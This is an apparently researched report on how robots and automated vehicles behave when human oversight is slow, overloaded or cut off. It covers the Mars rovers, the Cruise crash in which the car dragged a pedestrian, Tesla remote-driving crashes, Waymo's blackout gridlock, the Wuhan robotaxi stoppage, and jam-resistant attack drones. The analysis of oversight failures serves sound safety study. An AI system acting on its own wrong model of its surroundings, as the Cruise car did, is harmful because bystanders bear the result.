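Two successful drives are too few to estimate reliably how often the model would plan a dangerous route. If it did so one time in ten, it would still have an 81% chance of producing two safe routes in a row. The drives also tested the model together with the engineers who corrected its work. The model ran on Earth, where those engineers could inspect every command before it took effect. The drives show a way to use AI on a robot without live control, but they are weak evidence about what happens when operators cannot communicate with the AI itself.

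### Ingenuity's last flight

Ingenuity was a small helicopter that worked alongside Perseverance. Its designers planned up to five test flights over 30 days, but it made 72 in almost three years, according to GPS Daily's *NASA performs first aircraft accident investigation on another world* (2024). The flights lasted less than two minutes on average, so a typical one ended before any signal from it could reach Earth.

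On 18 January 2024, Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered for 4.5 seconds and began to descend at about a metre per second. *NASA's Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Has Taken Its Final Flight*, in Air & Space Magazine, reports that the helicopter lost contact with Perseverance about a metre above the ground. The team regained contact the next day. Images that arrived six days after the flight showed severe damage to the rotor blades.

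Ingenuity most likely crashed because its navigation system had too few ground features to track, according to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World*. The system tracked visible features with a downward-facing camera and was designed for flat ground with plenty of pebbles, but the helicopter was flying over steep, almost featureless sand ripples. As a result, it probably came down while moving sideways too fast. NTD's *NASA Identifies Why Mars Helicopter 'Ingenuity' Crashed on Its Final Flight* reports NASA's findings that the helicopter hit the slope of a ripple, pitched and rolled, and four rotor blades snapped. JPL's investigators had no flight recorder or eyewitnesses, and they say that other explanations also fit the data.

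The failure resembles distribution shift, although it was caused by what engineers had designed the system to do. A live link might not have saved the helicopter, because the descent took about 12 seconds, which would have left a pilot very little time to notice the problem and climb away.

Perseverance had a similar problem in November and December 2024. It measures its own movement by tracking features in successive images, and it crossed a 75-metre stretch with so few visible features that the measurement failed 34 times. On the first two drives the rover stopped and waited. For the third, planners switched off its usual response to such failures and required a successful measurement only once every 20 metres. They knew that the ground was firm and that the rover could free itself even if its wheels had turned for 20 metres without moving it forward. After another 26 metres it reached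 ground with more visible features, and the measurements worked again.

Ingenuity had to land within seconds using the information it had, whereas Perseverance could stand still for days while people on Earth worked out what to do. The team could use the slow link to prevent another error, but not to stop one in progress.

### Why checking beforehand works on Mars

Perseverance shows that pre-drive checks and conservative onboard tests can replace live oversight, but conditions on Mars make this unusually easy. On its longest one-day drive, the rover took about 4 hours and 24 minutes to cover 411.7 metres, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). It averaged 2.6 centimetres a second, or about 3 millimetres between tilt checks. The rocks photographed the day before a drive are almost certainly still in place, and there are no pedestrians to avoid.

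Stopping is also nearly always safe for a Mars rover, so the team can stop whenever it is unsure. In early 2024, repeated jolts to the brakes threatened to wear out a steering motor, and the team halted driving for two weeks while it found a remedy. Stopping can be dangerous for robots on Earth, such as a delivery robot on a railway crossing.

Even on Mars, stopping doesn't always help. In 2009 the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap and never got out. Perseverance's safety calculation might not prevent a similar accident, because it tests the shape of the ground and depends on planners to mark the sand. It also missed rocks that were mostly buried and firmly fixed in the ground, and the rover's wheels jammed against them while turning. Verma and colleagues changed how the rover drove in that area in response.

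This kind of oversight takes a lot of work. Up to 60 engineers have worked on the team that controls and maintains Perseverance's driving, robotic arm and sampling equipment. In 2025, the team could not finish testing a software update because technicians had taken motors from the test rover on Earth. The team installed the update but left the untested driving features switched off. A company with thousands of robots could not examine each journey so closely.

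The onboard tests are easier to copy. A calculation that rejects unsafe paths works the same way whether a person, a hand-written program or a learned model proposed the path. Engineers are developing onboard monitors for learned controllers on the same principle. On Mars, the calculation needs little more than the shape of the ground and the rover's dimensions, but on a street it would also have to predict what people are about to do.

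## Robotaxi crashes that a remote human did not prevent or helped to cause

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers without a driver. It shares the road with people who may move unexpectedly, but staff at a distant office can usually see through its cameras within seconds, which isn't possible with a Mars rover. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath, all while its link to the remote staff was working.

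Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from both investigations and judged the car more harshly than Exponent did.

### Two collisions in three seconds

At about 9:29 p.m., the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both crossed the intersection. On the far side, a woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

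The Cruise car had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. Its software used a deep-learning model to predict where people and vehicles would go, and the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But according to Exponent, the software checked only whether either path would conflict with the car's own route and did not account for what might happen if the two collided.

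After the Nissan hit her, the software recognised her only intermittently. But it detected that something was in the road ahead, and it began to brake a quarter of a second before impact. The car had slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her.

Exponent calculated that to avoid her completely, the car would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was when she landed in its lane. Drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to hazards they expect, so a human would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that fast reactions are supposed to be an advantage of automated cars, and this one took about half a second to respond. He also criticises the car for accelerating earlier, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, while the woman was crossing its lane. It did so because its model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The car could have slowed down for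 a person in a crosswalk without predicting what the Nissan would do, so this criticism holds even if nobody could have foreseen what happened next.

### Why the car drove on

After a collision, Cruise's software chose how to stop based on its estimate of the severity, which it made from factors including the type of object and the side of the car it had touched. After a frontal collision with a person, the car would make an emergency stop and stay there. After a side collision, it would pull over to the outermost lane to reduce risk by stopping away from traffic.

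The software classified this collision as a side impact. The car's body hid most of the woman from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. Only one raised leg was visible, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

The first error would not have mattered without a second one. The car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move, but its map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the spot as a place to stop.

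| Seconds after the Cruise car hit the woman | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again, dragging her |
| 3.8 | Traction control activates because her body resists the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and audio |
| 5.8 | The software detects that one wheel is out of step with the others and begins to stop the car |
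| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The first stop lasted a twentieth of a second. The car then dragged the woman about 20 feet (six metres) at up to 7.7 mph. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them as part of a person.

The car stopped because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the other three, which the software treated as a mechanical fault. Quinn Emanuel reports that without this fault check, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet in search of a place to pull over.

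The move to a supposedly safe state therefore caused part of the harm. Koopman believes it greatly worsened her injuries, and Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking. The Cruise car relied on its model of its surroundings to reach a safe state, and the model was wrong. The humanoid robot described earlier has a similar weakness, because its emergency stop depends on the software that keeps it balanced.

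The crash was only partly a failure of learned software. The prediction model was learned, but the choice between an emergency stop and pulling over appears to have followed set criteria, and the map error was a labelling mistake. A hand-written rule given the same wrong information would also have sent the car forward. Cruise removed much of the description of the car's perception software from the published analysis.

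### What the remote staff could do

Cruise's remote assistants were contractors in Scottsdale, Arizona, who monitored the fleet day and night, according to Fortune (2024). Nobody was watching this car continuously. Within seconds of the impact, it sent them a three-second video of the collision. Fortune reports that the car had already begun to pull over by the time the clip appeared on their screens.

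One assistant later recalled seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and seeing and hearing the bumps. Another recalled that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel found these statements in a Cruise employee's interview notes but could not check them, because one assistant declined an interview and the other did not respond.

If an assistant had connected five seconds after the impact, with a button to stop the car and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the command would have come at 6.5 seconds. The car had already begun to stop at 5.8 seconds, so for this error the working link made no difference to how far the car dragged her.

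The link was too slow to help with this error, but it might have helped with a longer one. If the wheel check had not stopped the car, driving 100 feet would have taken about nine seconds even at the highest speed the car reached, so a command at 6.5 seconds would have cut the drive short.

A simpler remedy would have been for the car to wait. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should stay where it is, at least briefly, until a remote assistant has looked at the scene. However, a car that waits in its lane blocks traffic, and San Francisco had already criticised Cruise for stranded cars. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles the following month, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary in this crash.

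Unlike the Cruise car, a car operated by its rival Waymo stayed where it had stopped after hitting a student in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that the car braked to a stop in its lane almost at once. A remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. The case was much less difficult than Cruise's because the student had walked away with minor injuries, but the order of events was better because a human was involved before the car moved again.

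The link to Cruise's remote staff became useful after the car had stopped, when rescuers used it to ask them to keep the car still while they freed the woman. This was about eight minutes after the crash. A bystander had called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise had.

### What followed for Cruise

On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Cruise later acknowledged that one stated reason was its failure to disclose, in a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had pulled forward and dragged the woman.

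Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators that day. Cruise planned to play the full video and rely on it to show what had happened. In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel did not find evidence that Cruise deliberately tried to mislead regulators, but its investigators spoke only to Cruise's side.

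An official at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid robotaxi rides, stated that a Cruise manager had described the crash by phone. In the account filed with CPUC, the manager said that after the collision the car "immediately stopped and contacted remote assistance". That description left out the seven seconds in which the car moved again and dragged the woman, and it made remote assistance sound like a safeguard that had worked.

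Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. The company dismissed nine other executives, cancelled its plans to expand and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

### Crashes with a human operating the car remotely

Cruise's software acted before a human could help, but a remote human was already involved in three crashes that Tesla has reported to NHTSA.

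Tesla told US lawmakers that its remote operators may drive a robotaxi at less than 10 mph to promptly move it out of a "compromising position". *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026) describes this policy and two crashes in Austin, Texas, both without passengers. In July 2025, an employee on board as a safety monitor asked for help. The remote operator took control, accelerated to 8 mph, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence, ArenaEV reports. The monitor reported minor injuries, according to Particle.news' *Unredacted NHTSA Reports Show Tesla Robotaxi Crashes Under Remote Control*. In January 2026, after a similar request, an operator drove into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph.

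The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026. A Tesla robotaxi had stopped on a dead-end residential road and needed help getting out. With remote support, it went onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump. Tesla wrote in its filing that the automated system "was being supported remotely", which could mean either advice or direct steering. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the support as remote driving and notes that this was the first crash Tesla had formally coded as remote operation.

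These crashes are evidence that a working link can add danger, but they don't show how often it does. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many times Tesla's operators moved cars without hitting anything. EVwire lists 17 Tesla robotaxi crashes in Austin up to March 2026, with an average speed of 5.9 mph, and two of them happened while a remote operator was driving. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* concludes that the automated system was not at fault in most of the 17.

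Remote operators also get the hard cases, since people call them when the car cannot proceed, so a high crash rate would not prove that they drive worse than the software would have in the same places. But a car that has stopped somewhere harmless is safe, and moving it reintroduces risk. In Austin, even a monitor sitting behind the wheel did not prevent the remote operator's mistake.

### How far a car travels before a remote driver can brake

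A remote driver sees the road late because the video takes time to arrive, and the command to brake takes time to travel back. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.1 metres during a total delay of 0.15 seconds, and 3.5 metres during a delay of 0.25 seconds, before anything the driver does can take effect. The driver's reaction time adds to this delay. Exponent cites research in which most drivers respond to an obvious hazard directly ahead within 1.5 seconds.

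| Speed | Distance in 150 ms | Distance in 250 ms | Distance in a 1.5-second reaction | Total before braking, with 250 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 km/h (10 mph, Tesla's limit) | 0.7 m | 1.1 m | 6.7 m | 7.8 m |
| 50 km/h | 2.1 m | 3.5 m | 20.8 m | 24.3 m |
| 100 km/h | 4.2 m | 6.9 m | 41.7 m | 48.6 m |

A delay of 250 milliseconds lengthens the distance a car travels before braking by a sixth. This is a moderate disadvantage, and a low speed limit reduces it to about a metre. A metre can still be too much beside a fence or a barricade, where Tesla's operators were working. But their crashes could also have happened over a perfect connection, if the operators had a poor view or misjudged the gap.

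In the San Francisco crash, the Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. Exponent gives a reaction time of 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected hazard at night. With a 250-millisecond delay, a remote driver who reacted in 2 seconds would have had 0.65 seconds to brake. The car needed at least 1.1 seconds to stop, so it would still have hit her, but more slowly. A driver on board with the same reaction time would have had 0.9 seconds, which is also too little.

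For remote assistance, signal delay matters less than the time it takes to get a human's attention. Cruise's staff connected within five seconds, which is fast for people who were not watching that car, but a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres in five seconds. A better network would shorten that distance very little.

### Allowing remote driving only where the car can stop by itself

Companies usually decide where to offer remote driving based on network quality. Some researchers have proposed choosing routes with good coverage and slowing the car when the connection weakens. Another proposal is to keep a corridor clear in front of the car so that it has room to brake if the link fails.

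Brettin and colleagues think safety decisions should not be based on network quality, because the manufacturer controls neither the mobile phone masts nor the number of other people using them, and a second network reduces the chance of failure without removing it. A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions engineers designed it for, such as types of road, weather and times of day. They propose giving remote operation its own domain, limited to conditions in which the car can reach an adequate minimal risk condition without any connection. The car would then have a planned way to stop if the link failed at any moment.

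They give the example of a motorway where the car's automated system can drive in dry weather but not in rain. A separate system that only has to bring the car to a safe stop also works in rain, but neither system works in snow. If it starts to rain, a remote driver may take over, because the car could still stop safely if the connection dropped. Snow would rule out remote driving however good the connection was, so an authority might permit the service in summer and refuse it in winter.

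The rule would make remote operation much less appealing. Companies often say a remote human can get a car through anything its software can't handle, but the rule would forbid relying on one in cases like the construction site described earlier, unless something other than that software could stop the car safely. The researchers propose using the separate stopping system for this, since its task is narrower than driving through. They concede that it would still need to be highly automated, because no human would be available to take over from it. A company that hoped to use remote drivers in place of difficult onboard software would still have to build some of it.

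The proposal is a concept that the researchers have not tested in trials. One of the four works for Vay, which develops and operates remotely driven cars. The researchers acknowledge that a remote operator might drive out of the permitted conditions without noticing.

The Cruise car was supposed to be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help, but it dragged a woman along the street while trying to do so. To count as able to stop safely, a car would have to do so even in the moments after a collision, when a person may be lying where its sensors cannot detect them.

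The rule also does not protect against an operator who steers into a fence over a working link. Safeguarded teleoperation, which blocks hazardous commands, might prevent such a crash. But it would be least reliable where the software had already failed to find a way through, which is where remote operators take over.

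## Robotaxis stranded when remote help was overloaded or systems failed

The Cruise car dragged a pedestrian because it moved again before any remote staff had looked at the scene. Two years later, robotaxis in the same city caused a different problem by stopping in the road until remote staff responded.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune reported. The outage affected nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark.

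Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes the software also asks a remote assistant to confirm that crossing is safe, and the car waits for the answer. Three days after the fire, Waymo said in its statement *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It also said that the outage had caused "a concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, which created a backlog and added to congestion.

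### From the first dark signals to the suspension

The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked about two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Waymo (2026) gave its own timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. San Francisco's transport agency replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which it prepared with the city's police, fire and emergency departments. The table combines these accounts.

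| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 p.m. | The main power outage begins |
| About 2:20 | Firefighters arriving at the burning substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own depots have lost power; city dispatchers begin calling its hotline |
| About 5:00 | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual number |
| After 5:14 | A stalled Waymo car stops an ambulance on its way to a call |
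| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about robotaxis |

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble at dark traffic signals during the first few hours. A Waymo manager told the city's Board of Supervisors in March 2026 that the company did not suspend the service sooner because its protocol was to let riders finish their trips, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once, because a car returning to its depot or looking for parking still has to get through intersections with dark signals.

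### Blocked ambulances, fire engines and buses

The robotaxis stalled on a day when emergency services were already unusually busy. Dispatchers received 3,978 emergency calls, about 40% more than on an average day, and the fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, compared with the usual 507.

The stalled car in front of the ambulance delayed its arrival by 40 minutes. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 p.m. and called again at 5:55 to ask when someone would come. The city gives no information about the patient. Meanwhile, at 5:32, dispatchers sent firefighters to a burning building near Grant Avenue and told robotaxi companies to keep their cars away. The first unit got there in four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another. Twenty-one minutes after the warning, a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo.

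Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted the company's chief executive.

The city identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked buses or other public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. SFMTA thinks these counts are much too low because staff prioritize other work over filing reports during an emergency. It also acknowledges that it can't fully separate the disruption caused by the robotaxis from what the blackout would have caused anyway.

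### How many cars stalled, and for how long

At a hearing in January 2026, Waymo refused to tell the state regulator how many of its cars had stalled during the blackout, calling the number a trade secret (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). According to figures it published three weeks later, 829 of its cars spent some time in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m., and they stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more because they could not proceed without outside help.

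Robotaxis stopped more than 1,500 times, an average of nearly two stops for each car in the area's fleet. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that this was the number of robotaxis that had stalled, but some cars may have stopped several times and others not at all. Waymo says that not all the stops were at dark signals, since heavy traffic and erratic human drivers also held cars up.

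After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff had to fetch the car after the others, at most 64 in total, though some of those cars had already parked out of the way.

Waymo has not published how long its cars waited for remote assistants. At the hearing in March, it also declined to say how long they had obstructed traffic. The widely reported 53-minute wait was on the telephone line for emergency services, so it is not direct evidence of how long the cars' own requests took. A third line, for passengers, was also overloaded, and a rider who spoke to Fortune (2025) gave up after about three minutes, got out and walked. The only firm figure for the cars is therefore two minutes, the minimum that Waymo's regulator chose for its definition of a stoppage.

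It is also unclear whether failing mobile networks contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout had knocked out mobile service and that experts suspected this had cut the cars off from their remote staff. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and does not mention mobile networks. A backlog can form only if requests arrive, so many of the cars must have had a working connection, though others may have lost theirs.

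### Why the backlog grows so quickly

One remote assistant can serve many cars as long as the cars need help at different times. If a hypothetical company had 1,000 cars, each asking for help once an hour, and each answer took 30 seconds, the requests would add up to 30,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep about eight people busy. Sometimes several more requests would come at once by chance, but hardly ever more than 20, so 40 people on duty would seem like plenty.

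Then a blackout makes every car request help ten times as often. Answering the resulting 10,000 requests an hour takes 83 people. The 40 on duty can answer only 4,800, so the backlog grows by 5,200 requests an hour.

With only 1,000 cars, the backlog can't keep growing like that for long, because a car waiting at one junction doesn't reach the next and send a new request. After about 20 minutes the backlog levels off, with half the fleet standing still. The staff then answer 4,800 requests an hour, so each car gets an answer every 12.5 minutes. It drives for six minutes and waits for six and a half.

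| People on duty (invented figures) | Driving time between questions, minutes | Wait for each answer, minutes | Cars standing still at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, normal day | 60 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 40, blackout | 6 | 6.5 | 520 |
| 60, blackout | 6 | 2.3 | 280 |
| 40, blackout, half as many questions | 12 | 0.5 | 40 |

Adding twenty staff would still leave 280 cars stopped, while halving the number of requests would nearly eliminate the queue. The example assumes that requests arrive evenly. In practice they bunch together, so the queue in the last row would be longer, because the staff there have no time to spare.

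Real queues can also be worse because the cars block one another. If the car at the front of a line is waiting for an answer, the four behind it remain stuck even if they get theirs. A resident told Fortune that he saw five Waymo cars crowding the junction outside his apartment.

### What Waymo has disclosed about its remote staff

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the people who help their automated vehicles. Waymo replied, in a letter published by Markey's office, that it has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, half in the United States and half in the Philippines. With a fleet of about 3,000 cars, that is about one assistant for every 43 cars. A specialised team in the United States handles the most difficult tasks, such as dealing with a collision or with the police.

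Waymo says that its assistants never steer or brake, and that the car can reject their advice. Cars get an answer within seconds on average. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and an American office, and 250 milliseconds to or from an office abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, criticises the longer delay, which could matter for a moving car. The extra tenth of a second makes no difference to a car stopped at a dark junction while its request waits in a long queue.

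All seven companies refused to disclose how often people help their cars, but Waymo's other figures put an upper limit on how much help its cars get. Seventy people on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo provides about 400,000 paid rides in that time. Even if the staff were never idle, they could spend an average of less than two minutes on each ride.

If each answer took 30 seconds, the same 70 people could handle 8,400 requests an hour, or about ten for every car in the blackout area. That should have met much of the demand, so either the cars sent requests very often, the answers took much longer than 30 seconds, or many of the staff were unavailable. All three are plausible. The staff also serve other cities, each may answer only the types of request they have trained for, and a dark junction full of confused drivers is hard to judge on a screen. Waymo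 may also have had a different number of people on duty in December.

Waymo also says in the letter that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions themselves before any human answers. This is hard to reconcile with the blackout, because Waymo told the state regulator that a car unsure about a dark signal waits until an assistant responds. These requests may belong to the small minority that need a human.

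Waymo says that a car that loses contact altogether can keep driving safely until it finds somewhere to pull over. Motional, Nuro and Zoox, which also develop automated vehicles, told Markey that their cars bring themselves to a safe state too. If Waymo's description was already true in December, the cars that stood at the junction with a working link but nobody answering were worse off than if they had lost the link, because they would then probably have left the road.

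### What the experts blamed

Philip Koopman, the engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune that the problem was an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He said the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and he thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started.

The timeline partly supports him. Waymo says requests did not rise much above normal until 5 p.m., which would mean the company took just under an hour to react. But it had warnings from outside before then. Firefighters had to move one of its cars at about 2:20 p.m., and dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3 p.m.

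Missy Cummings directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and used to advise the US road safety regulator. In *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, she argued that the federal government should regulate remote operations and require a backup for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman both want to require further permits once a company's fleet passes a certain size. Power cuts are common in California, and she rejected the idea that this one was unusual.

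In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith focuses on where the cars stopped. He has long wanted SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. A level 4 car must be able to manage on its own within its operating conditions, whereas a level 3 car may rely on a human to take over. Smith argues that if a car waits for help by pausing in a busy lane, as no human driver would, level 3 might be the more accurate label, even though Waymo sells rides without a driver.

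Smith also offered three guesses about the cause. The mobile networks might have failed, the cars might have rejected every suggestion from their remote assistants, or Waymo might have sorted and assigned requests badly, which would make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Waymo's account of a backlog fits the last guess best, but the company has not released enough detail to distinguish poor queue management from understaffing.

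Waymo called the blackout "a novel challenge" and told the regulator that it raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules. It said its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals successfully and that it had already identified improvements. But at the hearing in March, a manager said, "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard," according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo has since given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

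Waymo's argument that the event was novel is the weakest part of its defence. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley had called for emergency planning that covered lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants. A paper Wansley co-wrote two months before the blackout proposed testing companies in simulated emergencies. The city had also had trouble with the hotline before the blackout. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called it five times without an effective response, and the mayor had to send a text message.

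### More than 100 cars stop in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, in central China. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu. Callers told police the cars were "unable to move", according to The Star's *Wuhan police* (2026). A traffic officer said in a video cited by Reuters (2026) that at least 100 cars had stopped. Apollo Go had over 1,000 cars in the city.

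Some of the cars stopped on elevated highways. Police reported no injuries, though Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions online videos of stopped robotaxis that other vehicles had rear-ended. Passengers could open the doors, but some hesitated to step out into heavy traffic (GDN Online). One passenger told a reporter quoted by ForkLog (2026) that it took her 30 minutes to reach customer service.

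The cause is uncertain. Police said they were still investigating and gave a preliminary finding of "system malfunction", which could mean that the cars lost their connection, a central computer failed, or all the cars had the same onboard fault. Customer service staff told local media that the problem was connected with "network abnormalities", but EVMagz noted that Baidu had not officially confirmed this. If the network did fail, the cars' routine for a lost link was apparently to stop where they were, which is dangerous on a fast road.

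China suspended new licences for level 4 vehicles after the stoppage, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The pause also affected Baidu's competitors, whose cars had not stopped.

In San Francisco, enough remote staff could probably have kept most of the cars moving. There is no reason to think more staff would have done so in Wuhan, because a person can't guide a car that can't move or receive advice. Crews have to retrieve such cars in person, and 100 stranded cars need far more crews than a company keeps ready for an ordinary night.

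The earlier measure of risk covers only one robot at a time, but both events show that correction time in a fleet depends on how many robots are in trouble at once, since they all need the same staff, telephone lines and tow trucks. A fault that one person could clear in a minute on one car may last an hour when several hundred cars have it. Taxi drivers in a blackout also get stuck in traffic, but each can decide alone how to cross a junction. San Francisco's officials therefore want to require emergency plans from companies, with stricter requirements as fleets grow.

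### What the crash statistics measure

Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. It told the supervisors that the figure for San Francisco alone was 88%. These are the company's own comparisons. If they are right, the benefit is large and a good reason not to judge the cars on one bad evening.

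But the cars drove those miles with human help available, so the statistics cover the software, the remote assistants and the staff who collect stranded cars together. They don't measure how safely the software would drive without those people.

A robotaxi that lost its link would probably keep much of its safety benefit for a while. Waymo says that its remote assistants do not help with avoiding collisions in real time. A disconnected car loses advice in unusual situations, where its software already has low confidence. These situations may account for a tiny share of all miles but a much larger share of the dangerous ones. Measuring the effect directly would require many miles driven after the link had failed, and few such miles exist because cars that lose contact are supposed to pull over.

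Crash statistics also leave out most of the harm in San Francisco. They do not count a stopped car that delays an ambulance for 40 minutes, because it has not hit anyone. A more cautious car could crash less while obstructing other road users.

### Fewer questions and fewer checks

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often its cars request remote assistance. It can now mark an area as having a blackout to inform cars there why the signals are dark. The cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", its director of product management told the supervisors (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). An alert also warns the company when requests suddenly increase.

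In the invented example, halving the questions worked as well as doubling the staff, so this should prevent a good deal of gridlock. But it also means that no human checks the decision to cross. How much that matters depends on how often the human would have said no. Suppose cars had asked at all 7,000 of the dark signals they crossed. If assistants overruled the software once in 1,000 requests, dropping the check would let through seven crossings that a person would have stopped. If they overruled it once in 20, it would let through 350. Markey asked Waymo what proportion of requests led a human to change the car's plan, and Waymo withheld the figure as confidential.

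A human check can also be wrong. The senator's report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The car was supposed to be able to reject bad advice, but it followed this.

Dark junctions differ, however, and Waymo noted that police had to direct traffic by hand at some of them during the blackout. In November 2026, it recalled its cars' software because of problems with closed freeway lanes and with junctions under manual control (Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The recall may be unrelated to the blackout update, but it concerns situations where a car that no longer requests remote help could do the wrong thing without hesitating. Waymo also sends the blackout notice to every car in the area, so an error in it would affect them all at once. An earthquake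 that damaged the mobile network might prevent the notice from reaching the cars.

Companies can shorten the queue without giving up the check. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and puts fewer cars on the road if necessary. A company could also use a timer, as aviation does, to start the lost-link routine after a fixed period of silence. A robotaxi that had waited a minute for an answer could treat the silence as a lost link and pull over.

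That only works if the car can get to the kerb. After the blackout update, about a dozen Waymo cars were trapped on 4 July 2026 by crowds, traffic and road closures following San Francisco's fireworks, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). Some were stuck until their batteries ran out, and tow trucks had to remove them.

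## Attack drones that continue after the signal is jammed or have no link at all

A robotaxi that loses contact should pull over and wait for help, but an attack drone that stopped and waited would be useless in Ukraine, where both armies jam each other's links. Most attack drones in that war still have a pilot who steers by live video, and they often crash when jamming breaks the connection. Engineers on both sides have therefore built drones that continue without the pilot.

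Some of these drones follow a target that a human picked before the link failed. Others have no link to an operator, and their software reportedly picks the target. The difference matters to people near the target because it affects how much a human knew about the scene before giving up control.

### Following a target that a human picked

The Molniya is a cheap Russian drone that resembles a model aeroplane. Its operator chooses a target on the video feed, and software then keeps the drone pointed at it. If the link fails, the drone still completes the attack, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

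The software follows an object that moves and stands out from the background, without identifying whether it is an armoured vehicle or a bus. The operator alone therefore has to tell soldiers from civilians, and has to do so before the link fails.

CSIS says that every mass-produced version of the Molniya has this function, and cites reports of about 2,200 launches of one version in September 2025. Probably nobody outside the Russian military knows how many of those drones lost their link and finished an attack by themselves.

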